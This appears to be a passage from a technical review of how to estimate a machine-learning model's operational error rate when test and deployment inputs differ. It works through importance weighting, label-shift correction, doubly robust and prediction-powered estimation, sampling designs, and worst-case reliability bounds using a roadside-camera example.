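A density is probability per unit of volume, so its value changes when the units change. Suppose the average brightness of the camera's images is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every brightness has a density of 1. If the software stores the square of the brightness instead, the density becomes 5 for an image of brightness 0.1 and 0.56 for one of 0.9. The darker image now has nine times the density of the brighter one, although the camera's images are the same and 10% of them still have a brightness below 0.1.

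Järve and colleagues show that such a transformation can reverse which of two points has the higher density. They also prove that ranking images by density is the best way to detect unfamiliar ones if the unfamiliar images are spread uniformly over the chosen space, but nobody knows in advance which representation would meet that condition.

An encoder can also discard information. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it images of dogs. A standard measure of distance in the network's features separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Its training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network had not learned them.

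Similarly, an encoder trained before electric scooters appeared might give a scooter rider nearly the same code as a pedestrian. The estimated profile would then barely change as scooters became common, even if the camera's model missed most of the riders. Using more features does not reliably help. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most relevant directions in the features improved detection of unfamiliar data by more than ten percentage points on average, but the directions that worked for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Developers would need examples of the change to know which features reveal it.

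### Density ratios from a classifier

Correcting a test result requires only the importance weight of each test image, which is its operational density divided by its density under the test profile. This ratio doesn't depend on the units, because an invertible change of representation multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels.

Developers can estimate the ratio without estimating either density. They label n_test test images as 0 and n_op operational images as 1, and train a classifier to output c(x), the probability that image x is operational. By Bayes' rule, the importance weight is

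w(x) = (n_test / n_op) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

In the day and night camera example, suppose there are 10,000 images from each source. The test set has 1,000 night images and the operational set has 4,000, so a perfect classifier whose only input is whether an image shows day or night gives c = 0.8 for a night image. The weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which matches the increase in the share of night images from 10% to 40%. For a day image, c is 0.4 and the weight is 0.67, which matches the decrease in the share of day images from 90% to 60%.

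Small errors in c(x) can cause large errors in the weight. With equal numbers of images, raising c from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the weight from 99 to 999. Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers have to check that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. A trivial difference between the two sets can also make the weights useless. If the installed cameras run newer software that compresses images slightly differently, a powerful classifier can identify every operational image from the compression alone. It then gives every test image a weight near zero, and the weights provide no information about night or rain. Developers can remove such clues by training the classifier on selected features, but this brings back the risk that the features omit an important change.

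*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) proves the first guarantees for averages that use weights from logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. The two distributions must belong to the same exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian, and must not differ too much. The number of samples that guarantees an error of ε grows like 1/ε^8, so halving the error multiplies the number of samples by 256. This is an upper limit, so fewer samples may be enough in practice.

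Adil and Błasiok also argue, contrary to common belief, that estimating the two densities separately can work if both are learnable from a reasonable number of samples and few operational inputs have a very large weight. Their algorithm ignores test samples whose estimated weight exceeds a threshold. If some operational inputs could never occur under the test profile, even knowing both densities exactly does not help estimate the error rate on those inputs.

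### Tagging and counting

Developers can avoid estimating a probability density over images by sorting operational images into classes and recording the share of each class. They tag each image by hand or with a second model, or let an algorithm group images with similar features. The statistical error of a share depends on the number of independent images, not on the number of pixels. If 8% of 2,500 independent images show a rainy night, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 9%.

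Tagging errors matter most for rare classes. Suppose 2% of images show a rainy night, and an automatic tagger recognises 90% of them but wrongly tags 3% of all other images as rainy nights. It will tag 4.74% of all images as rainy nights. If the developers know both error rates from a hand-labelled sample, they can calculate the true share as (4.74% − 3%)/(90% − 3%) = 2%. This correction fails if the tagger makes more mistakes at the new site than on the labelled sample.

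Clustering needs no tags, but the clusters depend on the encoder that supplied the features. They may group images by colour or background and mix scenes with very different error rates. Clusters are useful for estimating reliability only if they meet Wiesbrock's condition that the failure probability is similar throughout each class. Developers can check this roughly by dividing a cluster in two and comparing the two parts' error rates on labelled images.

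### Checking an estimated profile

Developers usually check a density model by its held-out likelihood, which is its average log-likelihood on operational images that they did not use for fitting. They prefer the model with the higher average, provided both models use the same representation. This comparison shows which model fits better, but not how close either is to the best achievable average, which depends on the unknown entropy of the true distribution. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) cites an earlier finding that a high likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for realistic samples.

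Held-out likelihood is a weak check on whether an image model gets the frequencies of different conditions right. Suppose 8% of the true profile is rainy nights, as in the earlier table's column where rain is equally common by day and night. An image model halves this share to 4%, scales up the other three classes in proportion, and is otherwise perfect. Its average log-likelihood falls by only about 0.02 bits per image, while a small CIFAR-10 image takes more than 10,000 bits to encode. But halving the share lowers the estimated error rate of the camera's model from 2.06% to 1.50%.

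A two-sample test checks whether two sets of images could have come from the same distribution, and can also be used to detect distribution shift once a system is in service. To check a profile, developers draw samples from it and train a classifier to distinguish them from fresh operational images. If the classifier does no better than chance on held-out images, the test has found no difference, which is reassuring only if it could have detected one. In the rainy-night example, even the best possible classifier would be right only 52% of the time, and developers would need about 5,000 independent held-out images for an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. Artificial images also tend to contain small flaws, so the classifier may distinguish them from real ones even when all the frequencies in the profile are right.

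Li and colleagues check an encoder by training a similar classifier on its features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. If the classifier still can't separate them well, a linear rule cannot recover the difference from those features. Developers can run this check for changes they already have examples of, such as images with and without rain.

The most direct check is to test the method on images with known frequencies. Developers can assemble a set of images in which exactly 8% show rainy nights, run the whole procedure and see whether it returns 8%. They should repeat this with other mixes, because a method might get one share right by chance. In operation, they can check the estimates against the camera's clock and a local weather station. A profile that passes has the right shares of rain and darkness, but it may still be wrong about conditions that nobody recorded.

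### Inputs that nobody has recorded

Dong and colleagues call a region of the input space empty if it contains no recorded data. Some empty regions will receive inputs later, but most never will, because they contain only meaningless patterns or scenes that don't occur in the application. Their method does not distinguish between these two kinds of region. A kernel density estimate spreads some probability into gaps near the data by smoothing, and gives almost none to inputs far from the data, whether they are impossible or merely rare.

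If an assessor names a class in advance and finds no examples of it, the bound for failure-free tests also limits how common the class can be. If 3,000 independent operational images include no overturned vehicle, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of images show one. But if the model always fails on overturned vehicles, this class alone could account for all the failures that a 10^-3 target allows.

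Unforeseen classes are harder to bound, but the Good–Turing method can estimate their total share. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 50 kinds of scene appear exactly once in 10,000 independent images, about 0.5% of future images will show a kind not yet recorded. The estimate depends on how finely the developers divide scenes into kinds. It also doesn't give the model's error rate on the new kinds. In the worst case, the model fails on all of them, which adds about half a percentage point to λ.

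## Correcting test results with weights and a few new labels

Developers can often reuse test results from one mix of inputs to estimate the error rate on another. They weight each result by how much more or less common such inputs are in operation than in the tests. If they can also label some operational inputs, they can estimate the operational error rate directly, and careful sampling reduces the number of labels they need.

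### Importance weighting

The failure probability λ is an average over the operational profile Op(x), but the test inputs come from the test profile, whose density we can call T(x). Multiplying and dividing by T(x) turns one average into the other:

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx = ∫ I(x) · w(x) · T(x) dx, where w(x) = Op(x)/T(x)

The importance weight w(x) is the density ratio that developers can estimate with a classifier. The right-hand side is an average over the test profile, so n test inputs are enough to estimate it:

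λ̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(x_j) · I(x_j)

If the weights are exact, this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many test sets. It assumes covariate shift, so the model must fail on the same inputs in both settings.

In the day and night example, night images make up 10% of the test set but 40% of operation, so each night image has a weight of 4 and each day image a weight of 2/3. In a test set of 9,000 day images and 1,000 night images, the developers should expect 9 errors on day images and 50 on night images. The weighted error rate is (9 × 2/3 + 50 × 4)/10,000 = 2.06%, which is the operational error rate.

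Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j²

The effective sample size here is 10,000²/(9,000 × 4/9 + 1,000 × 16) = 5,000, half the number of images tested. Even this is too high, because the formula doesn't account for where the errors are, and nearly all of them are in the night images, which have the large weight. The variance of the estimate is (E_T[w² · I] − λ²)/n, where E_T is the average over the test profile. That gives a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, about the same as for 2,500 random operational images.

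### Large weights and missing inputs

The variance can be as high as the largest weight times λ/n, so a few heavily weighted inputs can make an estimate unreliable. Suppose the developers had tested 9,990 day images and only 10 night images. Each night image then has a weight of 400, and the effective sample size is 62. One night error adds four percentage points to the estimate. But the model has a 60% chance of classifying all ten night images correctly, and then the estimate is about 0.06%. The standard error calculated from the same results is also tiny, so only the effective sample size shows the problem.

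The algorithm by Adil and Błasiok discards inputs whose weight exceeds a threshold B. This limits the variance but leaves out all errors on those inputs, so the estimate can be too low by as much as their share of operational use. That share is 40% if the developers discard the ten night images. A high threshold avoids this underestimate but requires more labelled tests, and their number grows with the square of B in the guarantee for estimated weights.

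If the test set has no night images, weighting cannot help, because there are no night results to multiply. The day results show only that the operational error rate is between 0.06% and 40.06%, but the formula still returns 0.06%. One warning sign is that the average weight is 0.6, when it should be close to 1. Many developers divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This often reduces the variance, but it hides the warning sign and gives 0.1% in this case.

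*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) shows that whether weighting corrects a test result depends on how testers chose the labelled data. When testers picked a varied set of up to 300 items, the unweighted accuracy was too low, and weights from logistic regression brought it close to the accuracy on the full dataset. When they picked the items on which the classifier was least certain, the same weighting method made no difference. A likely reason is that such a set contains too few confident predictions to represent the rest.

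### Estimating new class frequencies

Under label shift, the weight of an input depends only on its true class. Wiesbrock's example is a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. If 57.1% of the animals in photographs from the deployment country are cats, its accuracy there is 90.7%, whatever mix of cats and dogs the testers used. To calculate this, developers need to know the share of cats, but operational images usually have no labels.

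The model's own predictions can supply it. Let C_ji be the probability that the model outputs class j when the true class is i. Developers estimate these probabilities, which form the confusion matrix C, from labelled test data. If q_i is the unknown operational share of class i, the model outputs class j with probability m_j = Σ C_ji · q_i. Developers can measure m on unlabelled operational inputs and solve for q:

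m = C · q, so q = C⁻¹ · m

Lipton, Wang and Smola showed in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) that this works even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, provided that C has an inverse.

For example, suppose a classifier reports a pedestrian in 90% of images that contain one and in 2% of images that don't. In the test set, 5% of images contain a pedestrian, so the error rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%. After a new bus stop opens, the classifier reports a pedestrian in 19.6% of unlabelled images. With two classes, the matrix equation reduces to the formula that corrected the rainy-night tagger:

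q = (19.6% − 2%)/(90% − 2%) = 20%

The new error rate is therefore 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. The developers have not labelled any new images.

A weak classifier would magnify small errors. If it reported a pedestrian in 55% of images that contain one and 45% of images that don't, the divisor would be only 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the measured share would become an error of ten points in q.

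*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) accounts for limited data by starting from confidence intervals for every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted share. Suppose the 90% comes from 200 labelled images, the 2% from 3,800 and the 19.6% from 10,000 unlabelled ones. The 95% intervals are then 85.0% to 93.8%, 1.6% to 2.5% and 18.8% to 20.4%. These intervals allow a pedestrian share of 17.9% to 22.6% and an error rate of 2.4% to 5.2%, with joint confidence of at least 85%. Most of the uncertainty about the error rate comes from having only 200 test images with pedestrians, so collecting more unlabelled images would barely reduce it.

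The main alternative, expectation-maximisation, uses the model's predicted probabilities. It adjusts them to a first guess of the class shares, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a new method, LEIP, consistently outperformed expectation-maximisation on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images.

All these methods fail if the images within a class change. Suppose the bus stop's shelter partly hides people, and the classifier now detects only 70% of pedestrians. It reports a pedestrian in 15.6% of images, so the developers calculate a pedestrian share of 15.5% and an error rate of 3.2%, but the true error rate is 7.6%. Label shift alone could also produce a predicted share of 15.6%, so the developers can't tell from that figure that their assumption is wrong.

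### Doubly robust estimation

Another way to reuse test results is to train a second model to predict the probability μ(x) that the first model fails on input x, then average its predictions over the operational inputs. Adil and Błasiok observe that in the standard analysis this method requires about as many samples as kernel mean matching, a popular weighting method.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. With N unlabelled operational inputs and n labelled test inputs, the estimate is

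λ̂ = (1/N) · Σ_op μ(x) + (1/n) · Σ_test w(x) · (I(x) − μ(x))

The first term is the average predicted failure probability in operation. The second uses weighted test results to correct the predictions. It removes any error in μ if the weights are right, and it averages zero if μ is right, whatever the weights are. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or μ is right.

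Suppose the second model correctly predicts an error rate of 0.1% by day but predicts 3% by night instead of 5%. Its predictions average 1.26% over operational use. With the correct night weight of 4, the correction adds 0.1 × 4 × 2% = 0.8%, which gives 2.06%. If the developers mistakenly use a night weight of 3, the correction adds only 0.6%, and the estimate is 1.86%, which is 0.2 percentage points too low. The prediction model alone would give an estimate 0.8 points too low, and the wrong weights alone would give one 0.5 points too low. The bias of the combined estimate is proportional to the product of the two errors, so it is small when both are small.

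When both parts are right, the variance is approximately E_T[w² · (I − μ)²]/n plus the variance of μ over the operational profile divided by N. In the day and night example with 10,000 operational images, the standard error falls only from 0.283 to 0.277 percentage points, because knowing that an image was taken at night does not reveal whether the model will fail on it. The gain is larger if μ can predict which individual images the model will fail on.

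### Labels that are missing for a reason

Test data may have labels for only some inputs, and the missing labels may not be a random selection. For example, a hospital knows the result of a blood test only for patients whose doctors ordered it. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend doubly robust estimation to cases with both covariate shift and selectively missing labels. Each labelled input gets the weight

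w(x) / π(x)

where π(x) is the probability that an input like x has a label in the original data. If annotators had labelled every day image but only a quarter of the night images, each labelled night image would have a weight of 4/0.25 = 16.

The method makes four assumptions. First, among inputs with the same recorded features, whether an input has a label does not depend on its outcome. Second, the relation between features and outcomes is the same in both settings. Third, every kind of input in the original data has some chance of being labeled. Fourth, the importance weights have an upper limit. Ulichney and Coston point out that the observed data cannot confirm either of the first two.

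The usual confidence intervals are valid if developers fit the weights, label probabilities and failure predictions on separate data, and if the errors in all three shrink faster than n^(−1/4). This rate is slower than the usual n^(−1/2), so developers can use flexible machine-learning models. But the errors of kernel estimates generally shrink fast enough only in fewer than four dimensions, so the method would need a compact description of each image.

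Ulichney and Coston tested the method on intensive-care records from four US hospitals. They trained a model on one hospital's patients and estimated its error at the other three, which had different mixes of age and ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error, making older patients more likely to have a bad outcome and less likely to have a label. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for covariate shift became more biased as patients' features had more influence on which labels were missing. However, a simpler method had about the same total error as theirs at two of the hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain to show which was better.

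They then used real laboratory results for four conditions. At two hospitals, the model's estimated error in predicting a marker of heart failure was much higher when the estimate accounted for covariate shift. The estimates couldn't be checked against the true error, because nobody knew the results of tests that doctors hadn't ordered. In further simulations, an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and the chance of a label, as might happen if doctors ordered tests for patients who looked ill. This biased every estimator, including the new one.

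### Choosing operational images to label

If developers can label operational images, they don't have to estimate weights, because they know the probability with which they chose each image. The simplest design is a random sample. The error rate measured on a sample of n images has a variance of λ(1−λ)/n, where λ is the true error rate. With 200 labels and a true error rate of 2.06%, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, about half the error rate itself. If the true error rate is 10^-3, getting the standard error down to one tenth of that rate requires about 100,000 labels.

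Stratified sampling divides the operational images into classes and takes a random sample from each. If class i has operational share p_i, and k_i of its n_i labelled images are errors, the estimate and its variance are

λ̂ = Σ p_i · k_i/n_i

Var(λ̂) = Σ p_i² · λ_i(1−λ_i)/n_i

Labelling each class in proportion to its share reduces the variance by only about 3% here. The best allocation, called Neyman allocation, makes n_i proportional to p_i · √(λ_i(1−λ_i)). For 200 labels, that means 36 day images and 164 night images, and the standard error falls to 0.75 points. A random sample would need about 360 labels to match that. Developers don't know the λ_i in advance, so they have to guess them or estimate them in a small pilot study.

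Taking more labels from inputs on which a model has low confidence makes an accuracy estimate more precise if the model's errors are concentrated there, but can make it less precise if they are not. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, divided images of handwritten digits into the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the least confident 10%, and took 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels from these groups. For models trained on correct data, the estimate's variance was 20% to 38% of that from a random sample. For models trained with two digits' labels swapped, it was about three to four times that from a random sample. These models were confidently wrong, so most of their errors were in the most confident group, which had the fewest labels for its size. If all the errors are in that group, stratified sampling with these proportions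 gives a variance about four times that from a random sample.

Li and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, which selects images so that activity in the network's last hidden layer has a similar distribution in the sample and in the full dataset. In 20 experiments, the variance of its estimates was 38% to 71% of the variance with random sampling, so it needed roughly half as many labels. The saving was smallest for the most accurate model. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) reports later experiments on a dataset with 100 classes, in which the method's estimates moved away from the true accuracy as the number of labels rose from 200 to 800.

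### Looking for likely errors

A representative sample of an accurate model's outputs contains few errors, so developers learn little about how to improve it. Guerriero and colleagues instead choose images that are likely to cause errors and correct for this choice in the estimate. If there are N operational images and each draw selects image j with probability q_j, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is

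λ̂ = (1/n) · Σ I_j / (N · q_j)

This is importance weighting with a test profile that the testers choose. The estimate is unbiased if every image that causes an error has some chance of being selected. Its variance is [(1/N²) · Σ I_j/q_j − λ²]/n, where the sum is over all N images.

Finding more errors doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. If testers draw day and night images in proportion to their error rates, they should find about 10 errors with 200 labels, compared with 4 in a random sample. But the variance is exactly the same as for the random sample, because the rare day errors have very large weights. If they draw in proportion to the square root of the error rate instead, they should find about 8 errors, and the variance falls by 44%.

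Guerriero and colleagues found a similar pattern with DeepEST, a method that chooses 80% of its images using a risk score and the others at random, and updates the selection probabilities after each image. With 200 labels and confidence as the risk score, DeepEST found an average of 65 errors by a digit classifier, while random sampling found fewer than 3. For a classifier with 100 classes, it found 131 errors and random sampling found 57. Its accuracy estimates were about as precise as those of the other methods.

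*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compares 13 sampling designs on 17 language models that classify computer code. The models detect duplicated code, poorly maintained code (technical debt) or security vulnerabilities. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when accuracy is estimated from 200 labels. All designs except random sampling use the same risk score, which measures how unusual a model's internal activity is for the class it predicts.

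| Sampling design | Duplicated code | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities | Model errors found in technical debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 80 |
| Strata spread evenly over the risk score (KCenterHT) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 80 |
| Strata with Neyman allocation | 2.0 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 74 |
| Unequal probabilities with Hansen–Hurwitz | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 85 |
| DeepEST | 5.2 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 106 |

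KCenterHT and a similar stratified design gave the most accurate estimates overall. Since the error of an estimate varies inversely with the square root of the number of labels, KCenterHT's results correspond to needing 36%, 46% and 22% fewer labels on the three tasks. DeepEST found more of the models' errors, but its accuracy estimates were much worse than those from a random sample. DeepEST is designed for rare errors, and most of these models are wrong on a quarter to half of inputs.

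Unequal-probability sampling has worked better in a large commercial system. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. This is similar to estimating a low error rate, because violations are rare and labels cost money. The system, which has run daily for more than a year, samples content in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score. The score has a small minimum so that no content has zero probability of being selected. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

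In their simulation with 10,000 labels, sampling with the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower, which corresponds to about 70% fewer labels for the same precision. Raising the score to the fourth power concentrated sampling too heavily on high scores. The interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself, and the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels. Making the risk score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed practically unbiased. This is a major advantage over estimated importance weights, which can bias the result when they are wrong.

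### Correcting machine labels with a few true ones

Pinterest labels its samples with a language model, which costs about 95% less than human review. But for rare events, even a few false alarms can distort the measured share. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the measured share is nearly twice the true one. Labeling more samples with the same model doesn't reduce this bias.

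Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few true ones. For the roadside camera, a larger model could label every operational image while people check a random sample. Let F(x) equal 1 if the machine label disagrees with the camera model's output, and let I(x) equal 1 if the true label does. In the form given by Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, the estimate from n images with true labels and N others is

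λ̂ = Ī_n + ω · (F̄_(n+N) − F̄_n)

Bars denote averages over the images in the subscript. The term in brackets shows whether the human-checked sample happens to contain too many or too few apparent errors, and the estimator adjusts for this. The best value of ω is the covariance of I and F divided by the variance of F, which developers can estimate from the checked images.

Suppose the camera model's true error rate is 2.06%, and the larger model flags 80% of the errors and 1% of the correct outputs. The larger model then flags 2.63% of all 100,000 images. People check 1,000 of these images and find 24 errors, an error rate of 2.4%. The larger model flags 30 of the same 1,000, or 3.0%. Because this is higher than 2.63%, the sample seems to contain slightly too many errors, so the developers reduce the estimate. With ω = 0.62, it becomes 2.4% + 0.62 × (2.63% − 3.0%) = 2.17%.

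For an error rate, the variance given by Zou and colleagues simplifies to

Var(λ̂) = λ(1−λ)/n · (1 − ρ² · N/(n+N))

where ρ is the correlation between I and F. In this example ρ² is 0.49, so the method needs about half as many human labels as a simple random sample. If the larger model wrongly flagged only 0.1% of correct outputs instead of 1%, the saving would be about three quarters. If its flags had no relation to the true errors, there would be no saving, but with a large enough sample the method would do no worse than using the human labels alone.

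Prediction-powered inference belongs to the same family as doubly robust estimation, with the machine labels serving as μ(x). Zou and colleagues note that doubly robust methods can in principle be more precise because they estimate the best possible correction, but that estimating it makes them harder to set up. Prediction-powered inference works with any existing model that was not trained on the images people later check. Its basic form also requires people to check a random sample of operational images. If the true labels come from the old test set instead, developers have to add importance weights, and the estimate again depends on the test set including every kind of image that occurs in operation.

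## Worst-case bounds when test and operational profiles differ

If a system passes every test, weighting the results to match the operational profile gives an estimated error rate of zero, however much the two profiles differ, so assessors need an upper bound that accounts for the difference. When the profiles match, N tests without failure support a bound of about ln(1/α)/N with confidence 1 − α. Bishop and Povyakalo extend this to tests whose mix of input classes differs from that in operation, provided the assessor knows the operational share of each class. Other methods cover every profile within a stated distance of the test profile, but their bounds are much higher.

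### Deriving the bound

Suppose the inputs fall into separate classes, and the system has passed n_i independent tests in class i. The failure probabilities λ_i are unknown. As with a single class, the assessor rejects any combination of values that would have made a clean run less likely than α. The remaining combinations satisfy

Π (1 − λ_i)^(n_i) ≥ α

The bound on λ is the largest value of Σ p_i λ_i among them. A computer can find it numerically, but the number alone doesn't show how the bound depends on the profile. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace (1 − λ_i)^(n_i) with exp(−λ_i n_i), which is never smaller. Slightly more combinations then meet the condition, so the bound can come out too high but never too low. Taking logarithms gives

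Σ λ_i n_i ≤ ln(1/α)

This works like a budget. Class i contributes p_i λ_i to the overall failure probability, and each unit of that contribution uses up n_i/p_i of the budget. The worst case puts the failures where they cost least, in the class with the fewest tests for its share of use. If the system already fails on every input in that class and some budget remains, the next cheapest class takes the rest. At 99% confidence the budget is 4.6, so five tests in the cheapest class are enough to ensure that it absorbs the whole budget. The result is

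λ ≤ max(p_i/n_i) · ln(1/α)

With fewer than five tests in that class, the formula still gives a safe bound, but a higher one than necessary. If a class has no tests, there is no test evidence to limit its failure rate, so the assessor has to assume that the system always fails there and add the class's whole operational share to the bound.

The share of tests in class i is p̂_i = n_i/N. Compared with the bound for matching profiles, the new bound is higher by a scale factor of

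S = max(p_i/p̂_i)

In the worst case, the failure probability in operation is the failure probability on the test mix multiplied by the largest importance weight of any class, which is 0.4/0.1 = 4 in the day and night example. If a better classifier had passed all 9,000 day tests and 1,000 night tests, the 99% bound would be 4.6 × 10^-4 on the test mix and 1.8 × 10^-3 in operation. The developers could have claimed the same operational bound with 2,500 tests in the operational mix, made up of all 1,000 night images and 1,500 of the day images, so the other 7,500 day images don't improve it.

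The original camera model failed some tests, so it needs a different calculation. A simple option is to find a 99.5% upper limit on the error rate for each class, then average the limits, weighted by the operational shares. With 9 errors in 9,000 day images and 50 in 1,000 night images, the limits are about 0.22% and 7%. The operational error rate is then below about 3% with at least 99% confidence.

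### A worked example with five classes

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the bound with 3,000 failure-free tests, only six of them in the rarest class. The table shows the bound their formula gives at 95% confidence after 0.1 of the operational profile shifts from class 5 to the rarest class.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share in use | p_i/n_i · ln(1/α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1.0 × 10^-3 |
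| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1.0 × 10^-3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 50.9 × 10^-3 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1.0 × 10^-3 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 × 10^-3 |

Before the change, every class gives the same value and the bound is 0.9986 × 10^-3. After the change, the approximate bound is 51 times as high, because only six tests now cover 10% of use. The exact numerical bound is 40.1 × 10^-3, so the approximation is 27% too high. It allows λ_3 to reach 0.50, although six clean tests rule out anything above 0.39.

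An older formula by Ehrenberger averages p_i/n_i over the operational profile instead of taking the maximum. For the changed profile it gives about 6 × 10^-3, far below the exact bound. The average is too low because all the failures could be in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of the operational profile. Bishop and Povyakalo report 2.07 × 10^-3 for this formula, apparently without the factor ln(1/α).

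### Padding the test plan

Developers who are unsure of the profile can run extra tests in classes that may be more common than expected. If a class's share might rise by Δp, then N · Δp extra tests in that class prevent the rise from increasing the bound. In the example this means 300 more tests in class 3. The worst case then moves to class 1, which has only 234 tests but whose share could rise to 17.8%, and the bound becomes 2.28 × 10^-3. (The paper's table gives 2.23 × 10^-3, but 2.28 matches both its formula and its stated increase by a factor of 2.3.) Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in total, restores the original bound for any profile in which no share rises by more than 0.1, but increases the number of tests by 50%.

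Bishop and Povyakalo also suggest giving every class a minimum number of tests, which requires fewer tests overall. With 50 very rare classes and a minimum of five, this adds at most 250 tests to a plan of 4,600. But five tests out of 4,600 protect the bound only while the class makes up less than about 0.11% of use.

If the developers know only that no class makes up more than a share p_max of use, each class needs (p_max/q) · ln(1/α) failure-free tests to support a bound of q. In Hawkins's road-sign example, even if none of the 1,728 combinations of conditions made up more than 1% of use, a claim of 10^-3 at 99% confidence would require about 46 failure-free tests of each combination. That is about 80,000 tests in all, more than the 52,000 images the project collected.

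### Treating the profile as uncertain

Padding allows for the worst share each class might have. *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) instead describes a method that gives the profile a probability distribution and updates it as data arrive. The method was developed for web services whose use differs from testing or keeps changing. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) applies it to vehicles, with road conditions as the classes.

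The assessor describes the class shares p_i with a Dirichlet distribution, which is defined over shares that add up to 1. Its mean follows the formula used in the scenario-suite method, which treats the prior as a number of earlier observations. The failure probability λ_i of each class has its own Beta distribution with parameters b_i and c_i, which become b_i + r_i and c_i + N_i − r_i after r_i failures in N_i miles. The distribution of λ = Σ p_i λ_i combines the uncertainty about the shares and the failure probabilities.

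In Popov's invented example, a fleet drives 500 miles without an accident and the assessor becomes less confident in its safety. The assessor expected the most dangerous of five road conditions to make up 10% of driving, but it made up 25% of the new miles, so the assessor now expects 23%. The accident-free miles lower the expected failure probability in every condition, but not by enough to offset this change. The expected overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. The probability that the rate is below 2 per 1,000 falls from 41% to 36%, whereas under a model that ignores road conditions, it rises to 56%.

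This result depends on treating the 500 miles as a sample of future use. If testers had deliberately chosen difficult roads, the assessor should update only the failure probabilities, and the mean would fall to 1.95. Consecutive miles are also not independent, so they contain less information about the profile than the model assumes. The model also assumes that evidence from one condition gives no information about the others. Popov acknowledges that this assumption may be hard to justify, since one fault can cause failures in several conditions.

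An assessor who doesn't want to choose a distribution can give each input class's share a range. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a set of priors, as the scenario-suite method does, but let the prior expected shares take any value. If the prior counts as s observations and m_i of M observed inputs belong to class i, the expected share of that class after the observations lies between m_i/(s + M) and (m_i + s)/(s + M). They also try an assumed range in a system where three language models vote on the hazard statements for a chemical. With the share of the easier class fixed at 20%, the estimated failure probability is between 3.6% and 6.2%. If that share can be anywhere from 5% to 35%, the range widens only modestly, to between 2.9% and 6.7%, because the two classes' failure probabilities are fairly close.

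### Bounds for any profile within a distance

An assessor who can't divide the inputs into suitable classes can instead limit the total distance between the two profiles. The bound is then the highest error rate under any profile within that distance, or radius, of the test profile. Researchers call this approach distributional robustness.

The simplest bound uses the total variation distance between the two profiles. If the distance is at most δ, the error rate can rise by at most δ. In the day and night example the distance is 0.3, so a measured error rate of 0.59% allows an operational rate of up to 30.59%. The rate would reach that bound only if the model got every image in the changed 30% of use wrong. If only the shares of day and night change, moving 0.3 from day to night adds 0.3 × (5% − 0.1%) = 1.47 percentage points, which gives the true rate of 2.06%.

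The f-divergences give tighter bounds by limiting the importance weights. They average a function f(w) of the weights over the test profile, and f penalises weights far from 1. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, build on an earlier result that the worst-case error rate depends only on the measured rate e and the radius. The worst profile gives all errors one higher weight and all correct outputs one lower weight. If D is the average of (w − 1)², known as the chi-squared divergence, this leads to

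λ ≤ e + √(D · e(1 − e))

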